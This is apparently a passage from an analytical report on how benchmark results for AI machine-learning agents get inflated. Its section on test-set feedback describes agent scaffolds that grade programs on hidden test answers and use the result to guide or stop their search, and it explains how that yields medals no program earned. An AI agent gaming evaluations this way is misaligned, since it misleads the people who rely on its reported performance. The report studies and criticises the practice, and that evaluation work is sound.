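| ML-Master, DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| MLE-STAR, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 9 | 3 |

Every combination won fewer medals on Kaggle than on MLE-bench, and the total fell by half. Kulibaba and colleagues conclude that MLE-bench inflates medal rates. The combinations also rarely won medals in the same competitions on both. This happened three times, and it would have happened about twice if each combination's medals had been distributed at random among the 15 competitions.

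This is the most direct evidence that rebuilt splits favor agents, but it is limited. Each combination was run only once, and agents' results vary between runs, so a difference of one or two medals could be luck, and some mismatches could have occurred even with identical test data. The six rows also aren't independent, because they cover the same competitions. Still, agents consistently do better on the rebuilt splits, even though they have more training data with the original split. One likely reason is that some original test sets differ from the training data in ways that a random 10% of that data doesn't reproduce.

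The pizza leak may have contributed too. Under Kaggle's grading, the five agents that Kulibaba and colleagues tested beat between 47% and 70% of people on the pizza task, far from the perfect score that OpenAI says is possible on the rebuilt version.

Kompete-bench combines the 15 competitions with 11 newer ones and grades agents on Kaggle. No agent won a medal in the newer group, so the paper reports the share of people each agent beat there. The paper's own agent, KompeteAI, beat an average of 14% of people in the newer group, compared with 47.6% in the older group. Kaggle grades both groups, so rebuilt splits can't explain this difference.

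Other researchers have also avoided the new test sets. *Agent Laboratory* (2025) took ten MLE-bench tasks, chose the best program using 20% of the training data and scored it on Kaggle's actual test set. *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* (2024) also took Agent K's results from Kaggle's grader, and reports counting no more final submissions than each competition allowed.

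That limit matters because entrants can see private scores after a competition ends, so a researcher could otherwise submit many versions and report the best one. Late submission is also slower than local grading, and it is impossible if the host has closed the competition. Competitions that run entrants' code add further limits. In the knee-scan competition, one program combining two public solutions failed because it exceeded the nine hours allowed on the hidden data. MLE-bench would not have imposed that limit on the finished program, because it asks only for a file of predictions.

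## MLE-bench's public leaderboard: unequal hardware, time and feedback

In October 2024, the best agent that Chan and colleagues tested on MLE-bench won a medal in about 17% of its attempts. By early 2026, several newer agents had passed 60%, and one reported 77.8%. These scores come from a public leaderboard that OpenAI maintains. Developers run their agents on their own machines, grade the results with MLE-bench's software and submit the reports through GitHub. The agents ran on different hardware and for different lengths of time, and some used scores on the final test data while they were still searching for a solution. In 2026, these differences led to a dispute over which results belonged in the same table.

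### The rise in medal rates

The table shows some of the record scores on OpenAI's leaderboard, followed by a later result from a paper.

| Date | Agent | Language model | Hours | Attempts that won a medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | 24 | 17.1% |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo | o3 | 24 | 31.6% |
| September 2025 | InternAgent | DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 36.4% |
| November 2025 | Thesis | GPT-5-Codex | 24 | 48.4% |
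| December 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 59.6% |
| January 2026 | PiEvolve | Mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 61.3% |
| February 2026 | Disarray | Four models | 24 | 77.8% |
| August 2026 | ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 70.2% |

The agent Disarray combined two Claude models with one from OpenAI and one from Google. Its lead came largely from the 15 hardest competitions, where it won medals in 71% of attempts and no other leading agent passed 47%. OpenAI later moved it to a separate table because Disarray's developers had reported using test-set feedback.

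Because OpenAI paused submissions, scores from after April 2026 appear only in papers and in proposals that it has not accepted. The highest of these for the full benchmark is from Huawei's *ScienceFlow* (2026), whose agent won medals in 54, 53 and 51 of the 75 competitions in three runs. *ScienceFlow* reports that this is 4.9 points above the best earlier result, but its comparison leaves out Disarray.

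Many developers test only on MLE-bench Lite, a set of 22 easier competitions. Lite no longer separates the leading agents, and six of the ten results that Huawei's team compares have the same score, 80.3%.

In May, warlockee reported 90.9% on Lite for an agent called Orze, based on a single run. The report replaces one of the 22 official competitions, on taxi fares, with one from outside the Lite set in which Orze won gold. Orze won no medal in the taxi-fare competition, whose grader warlockee considers faulty. On the official list, Orze has 19 medals, or 86.4%.

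### Different machines and running times

OpenAI recommends a running time of 24 hours on a machine with 36 virtual processor cores, 440 GB of memory and one A10 GPU. It doesn't require this setup, but asks developers to report any differences.

On 23 March 2026, in issue 138 on the project's GitHub page, a pseudonymous user called timeleft-- compared the conditions behind every leaderboard entry. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the issue's title as "The Leaderboard Separation in PR #130 Is Inconsistently Applied". The user did not mention any connection to a competing team.

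The entries' hardware ranged from a single V100, an old data-center GPU, to the two much newer H100s that one agent used. Running times ranged from 12 to 36 hours. Some agents could also draw on outside knowledge, including winning solutions to old competitions.

Some of the comparisons in the issue are wrong. The author wrote that Famou-Agent had nearly three times the recommended processor cores and over twice the recommended memory, but its 64 cores and 500 GB are 1.8 and 1.1 times what OpenAI recommends. The author also wrote that two H100s have up to seven times the computing power of a V100, but estimated that one H100 is 3.4 times as fast as an A100. Two H100s would then be about seven times as fast as an A100. Since an A100 is faster than a V100, the gap between two H100s and a V100 is larger than the author stated.

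A few developers reported results for the same agent with different resources:

| Agent | Change | Medal rate before | Medal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiEvolve | 12 to 24 hours | 52.0% | 61.3% |
| MARS, later MARS+ | One A100 to two H100s | 56.0% | 62.7% |
| ScienceFlow | One GPU to as many as two | 63.6% | 70.2% |

PiEvolve's comparison is the clearest, since the model and hardware stayed the same. The software for MARS+ may have changed along with the hardware. Huawei's team estimated its agent's one-GPU score from records of two-GPU runs, and the agent might have planned differently with only one GPU.

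Even so, the gains are much larger than those Chan and colleagues found when they gave GPT-4o more time or a second GPU. Newer agents seem to make better use of extra resources. But extra time doesn't guarantee a high score. The only entry with 36 hours scored 34.2%, while the agent MLEvolve scored 61.3% in 12 hours.

Differences of this size make the order at the top of the leaderboard hard to interpret. Each competition counts for 1.3 points, and most of the leading agents score between 61.3% and 65.3%, so a second GPU could add more than the whole gap between them. The choice of measure can also change the order. In one comparison in *MLE-World*, AIDE's standard search won twice as many gold medals as an alternative, yet the alternative's average percentile was 10.4 points higher.

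*Praxist* (2026) avoided these problems by running every system in its comparison on the same pool of hardware. It did not list its results beside the public leaderboard because the leaderboard's entries followed different conventions.

### How test-set feedback inflates a medal rate

An agent normally chooses between its programs using validation data. Test-set feedback changes the process:

1. The agent writes a program and produces predictions for the test data.
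2. MLE-bench's grader compares them with the hidden answers and returns the score, the medal or both.
3. The agent's scaffold uses that result to decide which program to improve, which to submit or when to stop.
4. The grader scores the submitted predictions on the same test data.

A test score reflects both how good a program is and how well it happens to suit those particular test cases. Choosing the program with the highest test score therefore favors programs that suit those cases by luck, and the same luck raises the final grade.

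Suppose a bronze medal requires 82% accuracy, and an agent has written N programs, each with a true accuracy of 80%. On a small test set, the standard error might be two percentage points, about the same as in MLE-bench's diabetic-retinopathy competition. Each program then has a 16% chance of reaching 82% by luck. If the programs' errors are independent, the chance that at least one reaches it is 1 − 0.84ᴺ.

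| Programs | Medal chance, choosing by validation score | Medal chance, choosing by test score | Average score of the best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 16% | 58% | 82.3% |
| 10 | 16% | 82% | 83.1% |
| 20 | 16% | 97% | 83.7% |

Choosing a program by its validation score doesn't help here, because the programs are equally good and luck on the validation data doesn't carry over to the test data. Choosing the best of twenty attempts by test score makes a medal almost certain, even though none of the programs is good enough to deserve one.

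Stopping at the first medal has the same effect on the medal rate. The agent grades one program after another and stops when one reaches 82%, which takes about six tries on average. Its chance of a medal within ten tries is again 82%. Stopping also keeps the agent from replacing a medal-winning program with a worse one, as AIDE sometimes did.

Real programs for the same task tend to fail on the same examples, so the inflation is usually smaller. If half the random variation in the scores were common to all the programs, ten tries would give a 54% chance of a medal instead of 82%.

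Real programs also differ in quality, so test scores help an agent find ones that are truly better, but someone facing a new problem would not have those scores. Selecting by test score in effect turns a single attempt into pass@k, and o1-preview's medal rate doubled on that measure with eight attempts.

Researchers can introduce the same bias without showing the agent any scores if they count the best program from a run instead of the one the agent chose. Huawei's team states that its agent, ScienceFlow, never received test-derived feedback. But ScienceFlow's Lite score of 80.3% equals the share of Lite competitions in which any of its programs had earned a medal by the end of the run. Either the agent chose a medal-winning program every time it had found one, which would be remarkable, or the score counts the best program from each run.

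### The dispute over separate tables

The argument began in February 2026, when hundredwz (2026), in *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*, submitted a score of 62.7% for LoongFlow, an agent from Baidu, and published the code. The user AtrixTang pointed to lines in the code that graded each program on the test answers and used the score to guide the search. AtrixTang also said that the LoongFlow team had acknowledged this elsewhere. The team did not answer the objection in the discussion of the submission.

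AtrixTang wanted a separate leaderboard for such agents. Another user, JunnHuo, replied that nobody could tell whether agents without public code did the same, and suggested labels showing how each entry had been tested. Joe Needham, who maintains the project, answered that developers did not have to publish their code or full methods, though the leaderboard shows whether they have published code. He accepted the entry on 20 February.

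OpenAI then added a column for known leakage, which it marks when an agent's developers say it uses leaked test labels. It marked LoongFlow and Disarray, and by 23 March had moved both to a table of additional submissions. In issue 138, timeleft-- objected that other agents with test-set feedback had stayed in the main table.

| Entry | Medal rate | Reported use of test results | Evidence | Table in March 2026 |
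|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famou-Agent, three entries | 43.6%, 59.6%, 64.4% | Guiding the search | Public code | Main |
| LoongFlow | 62.7% | Guiding and stopping the search | Public code | Separate |
| Leeroo | 50.7% | Stopping at the first medal | Public code and paper | Main |
| Disarray | 77.8% | Not specified | Developers' own statement | Separate |

Famou-Agent also comes from Baidu. According to the issue, the only MLE-bench grader in its public code converted each program's test score to a number between 0 and 1, then added 1 for a bronze medal, 2 for silver or 3 for gold. Any program with a medal would therefore rank above every program without one.

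The Famou-Agent team said that its feedback came only from a separate validation set. It emptied its public code repository on 15 March, after concerns about test-set feedback arose, though earlier copies remained available. By the time of the issue, it had published no code supporting its statement. The evidence on test-set feedback is strong for the published code but weaker for the version 2.0 entries. BenMyoung, a competing developer, noted in *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results* that the link for the leading 2.0 entry led to version 1.

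Leeroo's developers disclosed in their paper, *KAPSO*, that a run stops early if MLE-bench's grader reports a medal. The code also returned the full grading result to the agent's software after each valid submission, although the issue identifies only the medal result as controlling the search.

The person who filed the issue argued that OpenAI was penalizing openness by listing two teams that disclosed their methods separately, while presuming that teams that published less were following the rules. Of the 28 entries in the main table, 15 had complete public code, eight had partial material and five had neither code nor a technical report. The issue's proposal was to return to a single table with columns for hardware, outside knowledge and test-set feedback.

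The issue's complaint about incentives is convincing, since a team could avoid being listed separately by not disclosing that it used test-set feedback. Its argument for a single table, that nobody has shown such feedback to matter more than faster hardware, is weaker. An agent that uses faster hardware to train a better model should also do better on new data, whereas part of the gain from test-set feedback disappears when the test changes. AtrixTang similarly argued that disclosing the feedback does not make the score a valid measure of how well a program generalizes.

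BenMyoung's own submission shows how hard it is to check a team's assurances. BenMyoung said Cobra Agent, built by the company Dalpha, had chosen its final entries using only validation data. A reader then found that Cobra Agent's code checked submissions with a command that returns the score and medal thresholds, instead of MLE-bench's official checking tool, which returns only whether the file is valid. BenMyoung replied that the agent saw only "valid" or "invalid" and that the full output went into a log for debugging. The published code partly supports this account, since it discards the returned result, but the function that runs the command is private.

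OpenAI paused submissions on 24 April. Jin and colleagues write that it did so to keep results fair and comparable, partly because of concerns like those in the issue. The pause was still in force according to their October paper. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) reports that Famou-Agent 2.0 was still on the leaderboard in June. In a May submission, warlockee stated that the scaffold did not expose the agent to signals from the held-out test set. Such a disclosure forces otherwise silent teams to say whether their agents received these signals, but without code or logs OpenAI still has to trust their answers.

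### What Kaggle's contestants see

Kaggle teams also get feedback from test data, but only from the public part, so an entry that scored well there by luck loses most of its advantage on the private leaderboard. An MLE-bench agent that follows the rules has less information than a Kaggle team, and an agent with test-set feedback has more than any team had during the competition.

A fairer version of MLE-bench could split each test set in two, show agents a limited number of scores on one part and award medals using the other. Medals would then depend on fewer examples, which would add random error in competitions with already small test sets.

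### How much better models explain

Test-set feedback can't account for most of the rise in leaderboard scores since 2024. MLEvolve reached 61.3% in 12 hours, and timeleft-- found no test-set feedback in MLEvolve's public code.

Better language models clearly helped. In each of these comparisons, the scaffold had the same name and hardware, and only the model was known to have improved:

| Scaffold | Older model | Newer model |
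|---|---|---|
| AIDE | GPT-4o, 8.6% | o1-preview, 17.1% |
| R&D-Agent | o1-preview, 22.4% | GPT-5, 35.1% |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 59.6% | Gemini 3 Pro, 64.4% |

The AIDE comparison is the most reliable because Chan and colleagues ran both models in the same study. R&D-Agent's developers may have improved the scaffold in the four months between its two entries, but the gain is still impressive because GPT-5 had only half as much time.

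Scaffolds made a similar difference. Famou-Agent's score rose from 43.6% to 59.6% between October and December 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same hardware and 24 hours in both cases. This gain is larger than any in the table, though test-set feedback may have contributed. Toledo, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, also found that results depended strongly on how an agent chose which solution to develop and what kinds of changes it could make. In *MLExpert* (2026), one small model won medals in 47.0% of Lite attempts with the paper's own scaffold and 36.4% with Claude Code, a general coding agent.

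Experience from earlier runs can matter even more. *Why Solve It Twice?* reports that its agent, HASTE, won medals in 40.9% of Lite competitions on a first pass and 77.3% over several phases in which it saved and reused what it had learned. The second score is close to those of the leading agents, but it reflects more than a single fresh attempt at each competition.

These effects can't be added together, because a stronger model may gain more from extra time or a better scaffold. Separating them would require running the old scaffold with a new model, and a new scaffold with the old model, on the same machine for the same number of hours. The leaderboard has no entry for AIDE with any model newer than o1-preview, so we don't know how much of the 44-point rise from AIDE to PiEvolve came from the models alone.

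## What late entrants know: published solutions and newer tools

After a contest ends, winners publish their code and methods, and better tools appear later. A retrospective entry can benefit from both, because AI developers train language models on large parts of the public web and let agents use current software. An AI system that relies on a remembered solution may do much worse on a new problem. One that uses a better image-recognition model will do well on new problems too, but beating people who lacked that model doesn't show that it is more skilled than they were.

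### Four ways to reuse an old solution

| Route | What happens |
|---|---|
| Recalled labels | The language model reproduces test answers that were in its training data |
| Copied code | It writes out a published program almost unchanged |
| Recalled strategy | It writes new code but already knows which approach won |
| Retrieval | The agent looks up solutions or advice while it works |

Chan and colleagues define contamination as inflated performance that doesn't carry over to new problems. Recalled labels and copied code clearly fit that definition, but recalled strategy is harder to classify because it can be either ordinary expertise, such as knowing that a certain type of model suits photographs of leaves, or hindsight. With hindsight, an entrant in the M5 forecasting competition would have gained thousands of places by knowing that Walmart's sales in June 2016 did not rise as they had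 in earlier years.

### Recalled labels

In early experiments, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4's base model the first few rows of the passenger table from Kaggle's introductory Titanic competition, and the model reproduced several more. The table includes who survived, which entrants have to predict. The example shows that such recall is possible but not that it is common, because the dataset is one of the most widely copied on the web and is not part of MLE-bench.

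MLE-bench's rebuilt splits make the risk somewhat greater, because anyone can download the public training data from which the new test sets come.

The benchmark's main protection is its rule that an agent must produce predictions with a model it has trained. Chan and colleagues had a language model check the logs of every medal-winning run for violations. The checker flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's winning submissions as written by hand, but human reviewers judged all of them false alarms. Recalling labels would also be difficult in most of the competitions, since an agent would need the answers for hundreds or thousands of images, recordings or texts.

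The danger is greater when a language model predicts the answers itself. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) examined five papers that tested such models on public tables, including some from Kaggle. It concluded that the tables were almost certainly in the models' training data, and found that none of the five papers checked for contamination.

Asking a model to continue a table word for word, as in the Titanic example, can miss weaker memories. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) reports that such tests fail to detect contamination in smaller and open-source models. Its method creates altered versions of a table and asks the model to fill in missing values or recognize what belongs to the original. It then compares the model's results with those of simple statistical methods, because a model can guess correctly without having seen the table.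 For example, it could fill in some of the Titanic table by knowing that expensive tickets were usually first class.

### Copied code

Chan and colleagues checked for copied code with Dolos, a program that teachers use to find plagiarism in programming assignments. Dolos replaces the names of variables and functions with general symbols, so renaming them doesn't hide a copy. It then breaks each program into overlapping sequences of 23 symbols and measures how many of these sequences two programs have in common. Chan and colleagues compared each medal-winning submission by GPT-4o and o1-preview with up to 50 leading notebooks (programs that Kaggle users have shared publicly) from the same competition. No submission was more than 60% similar to any notebook, which was their threshold for investigating further.

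Newer agents have passed the same test. Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, applied it to the medal-winning programs of their agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and again found that none scored above 60% similarity. Although MARS searches the web, its scores were distributed much like those of AIRA-dojo, an agent that doesn't.

These results are good evidence against wholesale copying, but a 60% threshold can miss a lot of partial copying. MARS's best programs average about 1,100 lines. If one of them contained a complete 300-line notebook, and Dolos measured the shared fraction of the two programs' combined lines, the similarity would be about 600 / 1,400, or 43%. A notebook would have to be about 470 lines long for a complete copy to reach 60%. Small changes to the code's structure would also lower the similarity, because changing one symbol changes every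 23-symbol sequence that contains it.

Chan and colleagues had also planned to test Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but they gave up because Google's service repeatedly blocked the model's answers as recitation, meaning too close to existing text. The filter may have reacted to standard code that thousands of programs share, so the blocked answers are only weak evidence of copying. But because Gemini was excluded for this reason, the models that passed the Dolos test were not a random selection.

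Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-STAR*, used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the judge instead. They compared their agent's programs with 25 popular discussion posts from seven competitions, in 75 pairs, and the model judged every program sufficiently novel. However, they had asked it whether the program simply copied and pasted the post, so a program that used the winner's idea in new code could easily pass. They also don't report testing the judge on known copies.

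### Recalled strategy

Chan and colleagues ran two experiments that could detect subtler uses of memory. In one, they measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition. They calculated the average probability the model gave to each successive word or word fragment in the competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which are usually by winners. A high probability suggests that the text was in the training data. They found no correlation between this familiarity and GPT-4o's score on the competition, scaled between the sample submission and the gold threshold.

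This is evidence against a large, general advantage from having seen the winners' posts. But average probability is an imperfect measure of familiarity, because it is also high for plainly written text that is easy to predict. Difficulty could also hide an effect. If the hardest competitions attracted the longest and most widely quoted discussions, GPT-4o would be most familiar with the problems it was least able to solve.

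In the other experiment, they rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to remove the names, any mention of Kaggle and unnecessary background. GPT-4o, using the AIDE scaffold, won medals in 8.5% ± 0.6 of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% ± 1.0 with the rewritten ones.

The two rates are almost equal, but the experiment was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. The standard error of the difference is √(0.6² + 1.0²), or about 1.2 percentage points, so the disguise could have lowered GPT-4o's medal rate by up to about 2.4 points, which would be more than a quarter of its medals.

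The rewriting also left identifying details in place. Chan and colleagues print one rewritten description in full, for the competition on the magnetic interaction between atoms. The task is still to predict the "scalar_coupling_constant" between pairs of atoms, and the description keeps the original file names, column names and scoring formula. A model that had seen discussions of this competition could probably recognize it from those details alone.

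GPT-4o may have been too weak to benefit from what it had memorized. It won few medals, and the agents often failed to fix bugs. A stronger model could memorize the same winning strategy and carry it out. Chan and colleagues say their findings might not hold for later models. The 2025 and 2026 tests on newer agents checked for copied code or text, but not for recalled strategies.

### The tests on AtCoder problems

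Imajuku and colleagues used contest dates to check for contamination in ALE-Bench. A model that depends on published solutions should do worse on contests held after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. They plotted each model's performance on every problem against the contest date and saw no notable change at the cutoff.

Dates are more informative on AtCoder than on Kaggle because performance already accounts for the strength of the field, but this test has few recent problems. ALE-Bench stops at April 2025. DeepSeek-R1's cutoff isn't public, so Imajuku and colleagues used its January 2025 release date, and AtCoder's usual schedule leaves only about three to five contests after that. The spread of o4-mini-high's results suggests a standard deviation of roughly 500 points. If another model's results vary as much, with 36 problems before the cutoff and four after it, the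 standard error of the difference in average performance is about 260 points, so even a 400-point drop could easily be due to chance.

An AtCoder contest organizer then read all 12 programs that reached a performance of 2000 or more when models refined their own work. The organizer knew the leading human solutions and found that none of the programs closely resembled them in style or logic. An expert can recognize a borrowed idea that Dolos would miss, so this review is better evidence about recalled strategy than a similarity score. But the organizer also co-wrote the paper, so was not an independent judge, and is unlikely to know every solution from contests with about 1,000 entrants each. A model could also have recalled only that simulated annealing won a particular contest, which would save it hours of trial and error and leave no trace in the code.

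### Searching the web and carrying prepared knowledge

Some agents get outside knowledge openly. MLE-STAR first uses Google to find four candidate models suited to the competition, each with example code. It writes and tests a program for each, then combines the best ones until the validation score stops improving. It then repeatedly finds the part of the program that affects the score most and tries to improve it. MARS also searches the web for candidate models, starting with the simplest and moving on to more complex ones.

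In *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prepared ML-Master 2.0 with lessons from 407 Kaggle competitions that are not in MLE-bench. For each competition, the system stores a short task description and advice, such as reliable types of model, ways to prepare the data and good starting settings. When it receives a new task, it looks for the most similar descriptions and adds their advice to the language model's instructions.

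MLE-bench bars agents from viewing other people's solutions, but not from looking up general methods. The distinction can be hard to maintain. MLE-STAR's search starts from the competition's description, for example, so the results could include pages about that competition. Chen and colleagues had a language model check the logs of MARS's medal-winning runs, and it found no attempt to access unauthorized material. ALE-Bench's rule is stricter and bars any page that mentions AtCoder or the problem's name.

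All three systems did much better than the agents their developers compared them with, but outside knowledge was never the only difference.

| System | Medal rate | Compared with | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-STAR | 43.9% (Lite) | AIDE, 25.8% | Targeted refinement, combining of solutions |
| MARS | 56.0% | AIRA-dojo, 37.8% | Code in modules, memory of lessons, cost-aware search |
| ML-Master 2.0 | 56.4% | ML-Master, 29.3% | Newer language model, twice the hours, new memory system |

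The MLE-STAR and MARS papers also report tests with parts of each system removed, to measure each part's contribution. MLE-STAR still won medals in 37.9% of attempts when it did not combine its final solutions. That is 12 points more than AIDE, a lead that reflects web search and refinement together. Chen and colleagues tested MARS without its modules, without its memory, and with other methods of searching through programs, but they do not report a version without the web. The closest to a separate test of prepared knowledge is from AtCoder, where expert hints gave ALE-Agent a small and uneven gain.

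A controlled comparison suggests that outside knowledge may matter less for the newest models. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared a plain agent with four elaborate systems on 30 MLE-bench competitions, using the same language models, hardware and time limit. The plain agent was one language model working in a single long session with basic tools for editing files and running code. One of the four systems, MLEvolve, comes with a prepared list of recommended models. The plain agent matched or beat every system with every leading language model. MLEvolve had a higher average than the plain agent only with Gemma 4 31B, a small model, and that difference was within the margin of error.

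The systems differed in many other ways, so this is indirect evidence about prepared knowledge. The result could mean either that a strong language model has enough general expertise to choose good methods by itself, or that its training already included the solutions a weaker model would have to look up. In the second case, banning web search would hide the advantage without removing it.

People learn from earlier contests too. Kaggle's archive of winners' write-ups is public, and serious contestants have good reason to study it. MLE-bench includes the Herbarium competitions from 2020, 2021 and 2022, in which entrants identify plants from dried specimens. Someone entering in 2022 could read how others had won the previous two. On this view, ML-Master 2.0 did only what an experienced person does.

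The argument is sound for write-ups that appeared before the contest. It doesn't cover write-ups of the same contest, which no contestant could have read, or advice from later contests. Leaving out write-ups of MLE-bench's 75 competitions doesn't remove that later advice, so an agent re-entering a contest from 2013 could still use lessons learned in 2022. A fairer version would give the agent only material that was public on the day each contest opened.

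### Newer tools on old competitions

Some of MLE-bench's competitions are more than ten years old. In one, the ICML 2013 Whale Challenge, entrants had to detect right whale calls in underwater recordings. Two years later, researchers introduced ResNet, a type of neural network that became a standard choice for recognizing images. The entrants also didn't have XGBoost, which its developers described in a 2016 paper and which is now a standard tool for data in tables.

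Nam and colleagues ran MLE-STAR on the whale task with two language models. It averaged 0.9903 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.9888 with Claude Sonnet 4. The score is the chance that a program rates a random recording with a call above a random recording without one, so with either model the programs ordered about 99 of 100 such pairs correctly. They used only half of the original training data.

The choice of language model made almost no difference on the whale task. On another old task, cleaning up scans of dirty documents, Claude's programs had less than a quarter of the error of Gemini's. One explanation is that modern tools make the whale task easy enough for any competent agent to reach nearly the same score. Three runs per model are too few to establish this, but if it is true, a high rank on the whale leaderboard reflects progress since 2013 much more than the agent's skill.

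The gap in tools is smaller for later contests. People who entered Dogs vs. Cats Redux, a photo-sorting competition that ended in 2017, could use ResNet but not EfficientNet or vision transformers, two newer types of image model from around 2020.

But agents don't always use newer tools. Nam and colleagues noticed that language models sometimes suggested logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, for classifying toxic comments. In image competitions, AIDE mostly chose ResNet, while MLE-STAR mostly used EfficientNet or vision transformers. MLE-STAR won medals in 37% of its attempts at these competitions and AIDE in 26%.

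Nam and colleagues credit the newer image models for this difference, but the evidence is thin. The percentages match 10 and 7 medals in 27 attempts, a gap of only three. By that count, MLE-STAR's lead was about twice as large in the remaining competitions, where image models can't be the reason. The way it refines and combines solutions may therefore explain much of the gain in image competitions too.

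Chan and colleagues write that they may have to update their difficulty ratings as methods improve. New ratings would help readers see which tasks are now simple, but they wouldn't change the medal thresholds, which are based on the scores people achieved during the original contests.

### Medals by date, and the changing field

The agents that Chan and colleagues tested won medals in competitions that ended from 2013 to 2022 but struggled to win any in later ones. Kulibaba and colleagues' agent, scored on Kaggle's own grader, also did much worse in newer competitions than in older ones.

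Contamination would produce this pattern, since people have had more time to discuss older contests online. Progress in tools would also produce it, and so would harder recent competitions, which Chan and colleagues say are common. The plot doesn't show which of these explanations is right, and all three could be true.

The strength of the competitors also changes, so an old medal can be easier or harder to win than a new one. The example below shows how by applying Kaggle's real medal rules to an invented competition.

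| Field | Teams | Medals go to | Score needed for a medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 serious teams | 500 | Top 100 | That of the 100th-best serious team |
| The same, plus 1,500 beginners with weak entries | 2,000 | Top 200 | That of the 200th-best serious team |
| The same, but 300 beginners submit a public notebook good enough for 60th place | 2,000 | Top 200 | That of the 60th-best serious team |

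Medals become easier to win when weak entrants join, because the number of medals grows with the number of entrants. High percentiles likewise became easier to reach in Hash Code as the contest grew. Shared notebooks make medals harder to win, because they let beginners submit strong entries.

A late entrant can also win a medal by remembering a shared notebook. In the last row of the table, 301 teams have the same score, but Kaggle has only 141 medals left for them, 41 silver and 100 bronze. A late entrant that reproduces the notebook reaches the threshold, so MLE-bench always gives it a medal. The essay-grading competition, where the gold and bronze thresholds were almost equal, may be a real case of such crowding. But teams can also reach similar scores independently, so the narrow gap doesn't prove that they shared code.

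### Separating memory from tools

A new contest is the best protection against contamination, because nobody has published solutions to it. In live entries such as ALE-Agent's, people also have access to the tools of the same year. *AgentGA* (2026) reports results from old Kaggle competitions and advises readers to treat the share of people an agent beats as its performance with whatever public knowledge the language model already has. It suggests adding newer competitions or ones whose solutions are harder to find. It also compares agents that use the same language model, which makes contamination less of a concern when comparing the agents with each other, but not when comparing them with people.

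Disguised tasks can reuse old data, so evaluators don't have to wait for new contests. A stronger test than MLE-bench's would have to change the file names, column names and units as well as the description. This is practical for tables but much harder for a collection of whale calls or X-rays, which a model could recognize from the subject alone. Disguising a task also doesn't remove the advantage late entrants get from newer tools.

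Researchers can measure the effect of newer tools by entering a simple modern program in the old contest and seeing where it ranks. The program should follow a fixed recipe, such as training a standard image model with its usual settings, with no search by a language model. If the recipe alone would have won a bronze medal, an agent's bronze in the same contest is weak evidence of the agent's own ability.

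Nam and colleagues report a comparison of this kind for four tabular Kaggle tasks that are not in MLE-bench. AutoGluon, released in 2020, automatically trains and combines standard models without a language model. DS-Agent is an earlier AI agent that relies on Kaggle solutions selected by people.

| Task | AutoGluon | DS-Agent, GPT-4 | MLE-STAR, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising cost (error) | 0.2707 | 0.2947 | 0.2911 |
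| Blueberry yield (error) | 305 | 267 | 163 |
| Spaceship Titanic (accuracy) | 0.8044 | 0.7977 | 0.8091 |
| Enzymes (ranking score) | 0.8683 | 0.8322 | 0.9101 |

Lower is better in the first two rows and higher in the last two. AutoGluon beat DS-Agent on three of the four tasks, even though DS-Agent had GPT-4 and a library of human solutions. It also beat MLE-STAR on one task and came close on another. MLE-STAR did far better on the blueberry and enzyme tasks, so the agent added something there that the standard tool couldn't. The comparison doesn't include human ranks, so it can't show how many leaderboard places an entrant would gain by using AutoGluon.

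Running the same baseline on old and new contests would also help separate the effect of newer tools from that of remembered solutions. Suppose a baseline beats 70% of people in old contests and an agent beats 85%. If the baseline falls to 40% and the agent to 58% in contests held after the agent's training, the agent has kept its lead, and better tools or weaker competitors probably explain most of its success in the old contests. If the baseline stays at 70% but the agent falls to 72%, remembered solutions become the more likely explanation.

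This works only if researchers choose the baseline without hindsight. A researcher who picks an image model because it won similar contests has put some of the winners' knowledge into the baseline, so the agent will seem to add less than it did. Using a general tool such as AutoGluon with default settings on every contest reduces that risk.

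## ISUCON 2026 and AtCoder: human fields that already use AI

New contests avoid the problem of published solutions, but people now enter them with their own AI agents. ISUCON 2026, an eight-hour Japanese contest in speeding up a slow web service, did not restrict AI, and the winner reportedly left an agent to work alone all day. If a new AI system had come second there, it would have lost to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and to the engineer who spent months preparing that agent.

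### A problem enlarged for AI

ISUCON (2026) planned its 2026 contest as a mainly online event on 31 October for about 1,000 teams of one to three people. Every team receives the same deliberately inefficient service. The organizers' benchmark program simulates the service's users for a minute and awards points for each successful action.

The service, ISUReal, was a photo-sharing app with users in Asia, Europe and America. Speed earned points both directly and by leading satisfied users to invite new ones. A user who completed the app's daily posting step within 0.25 seconds invited two friends for the next simulated day, while one who waited two seconds or more invited nobody.

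*ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評* (whywaita, 2026), the organizers' review, reports that the problem's writers repeatedly discussed banning or limiting AI. They feared that the contest would become a competition in spending on coding agents. They still allowed unrestricted AI use, partly because they could not enforce a complete ban and partly because they thought the fastest entry should win however it was made.

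Earlier ISUCON problems contained so much work that barely one team could finish all the intended improvements. This time the writers assumed that teams could do far more, and added elements they would once have left out as too much for eight hours:

- The service ran on four servers in three regions. Traffic between regions had a 100-millisecond delay and limited bandwidth.
- Each server had to check every uploaded photo and sign every image address with a slow method that teams could not replace.
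- Some simulated users attacked the service, and teams could recognize them only from its logs.
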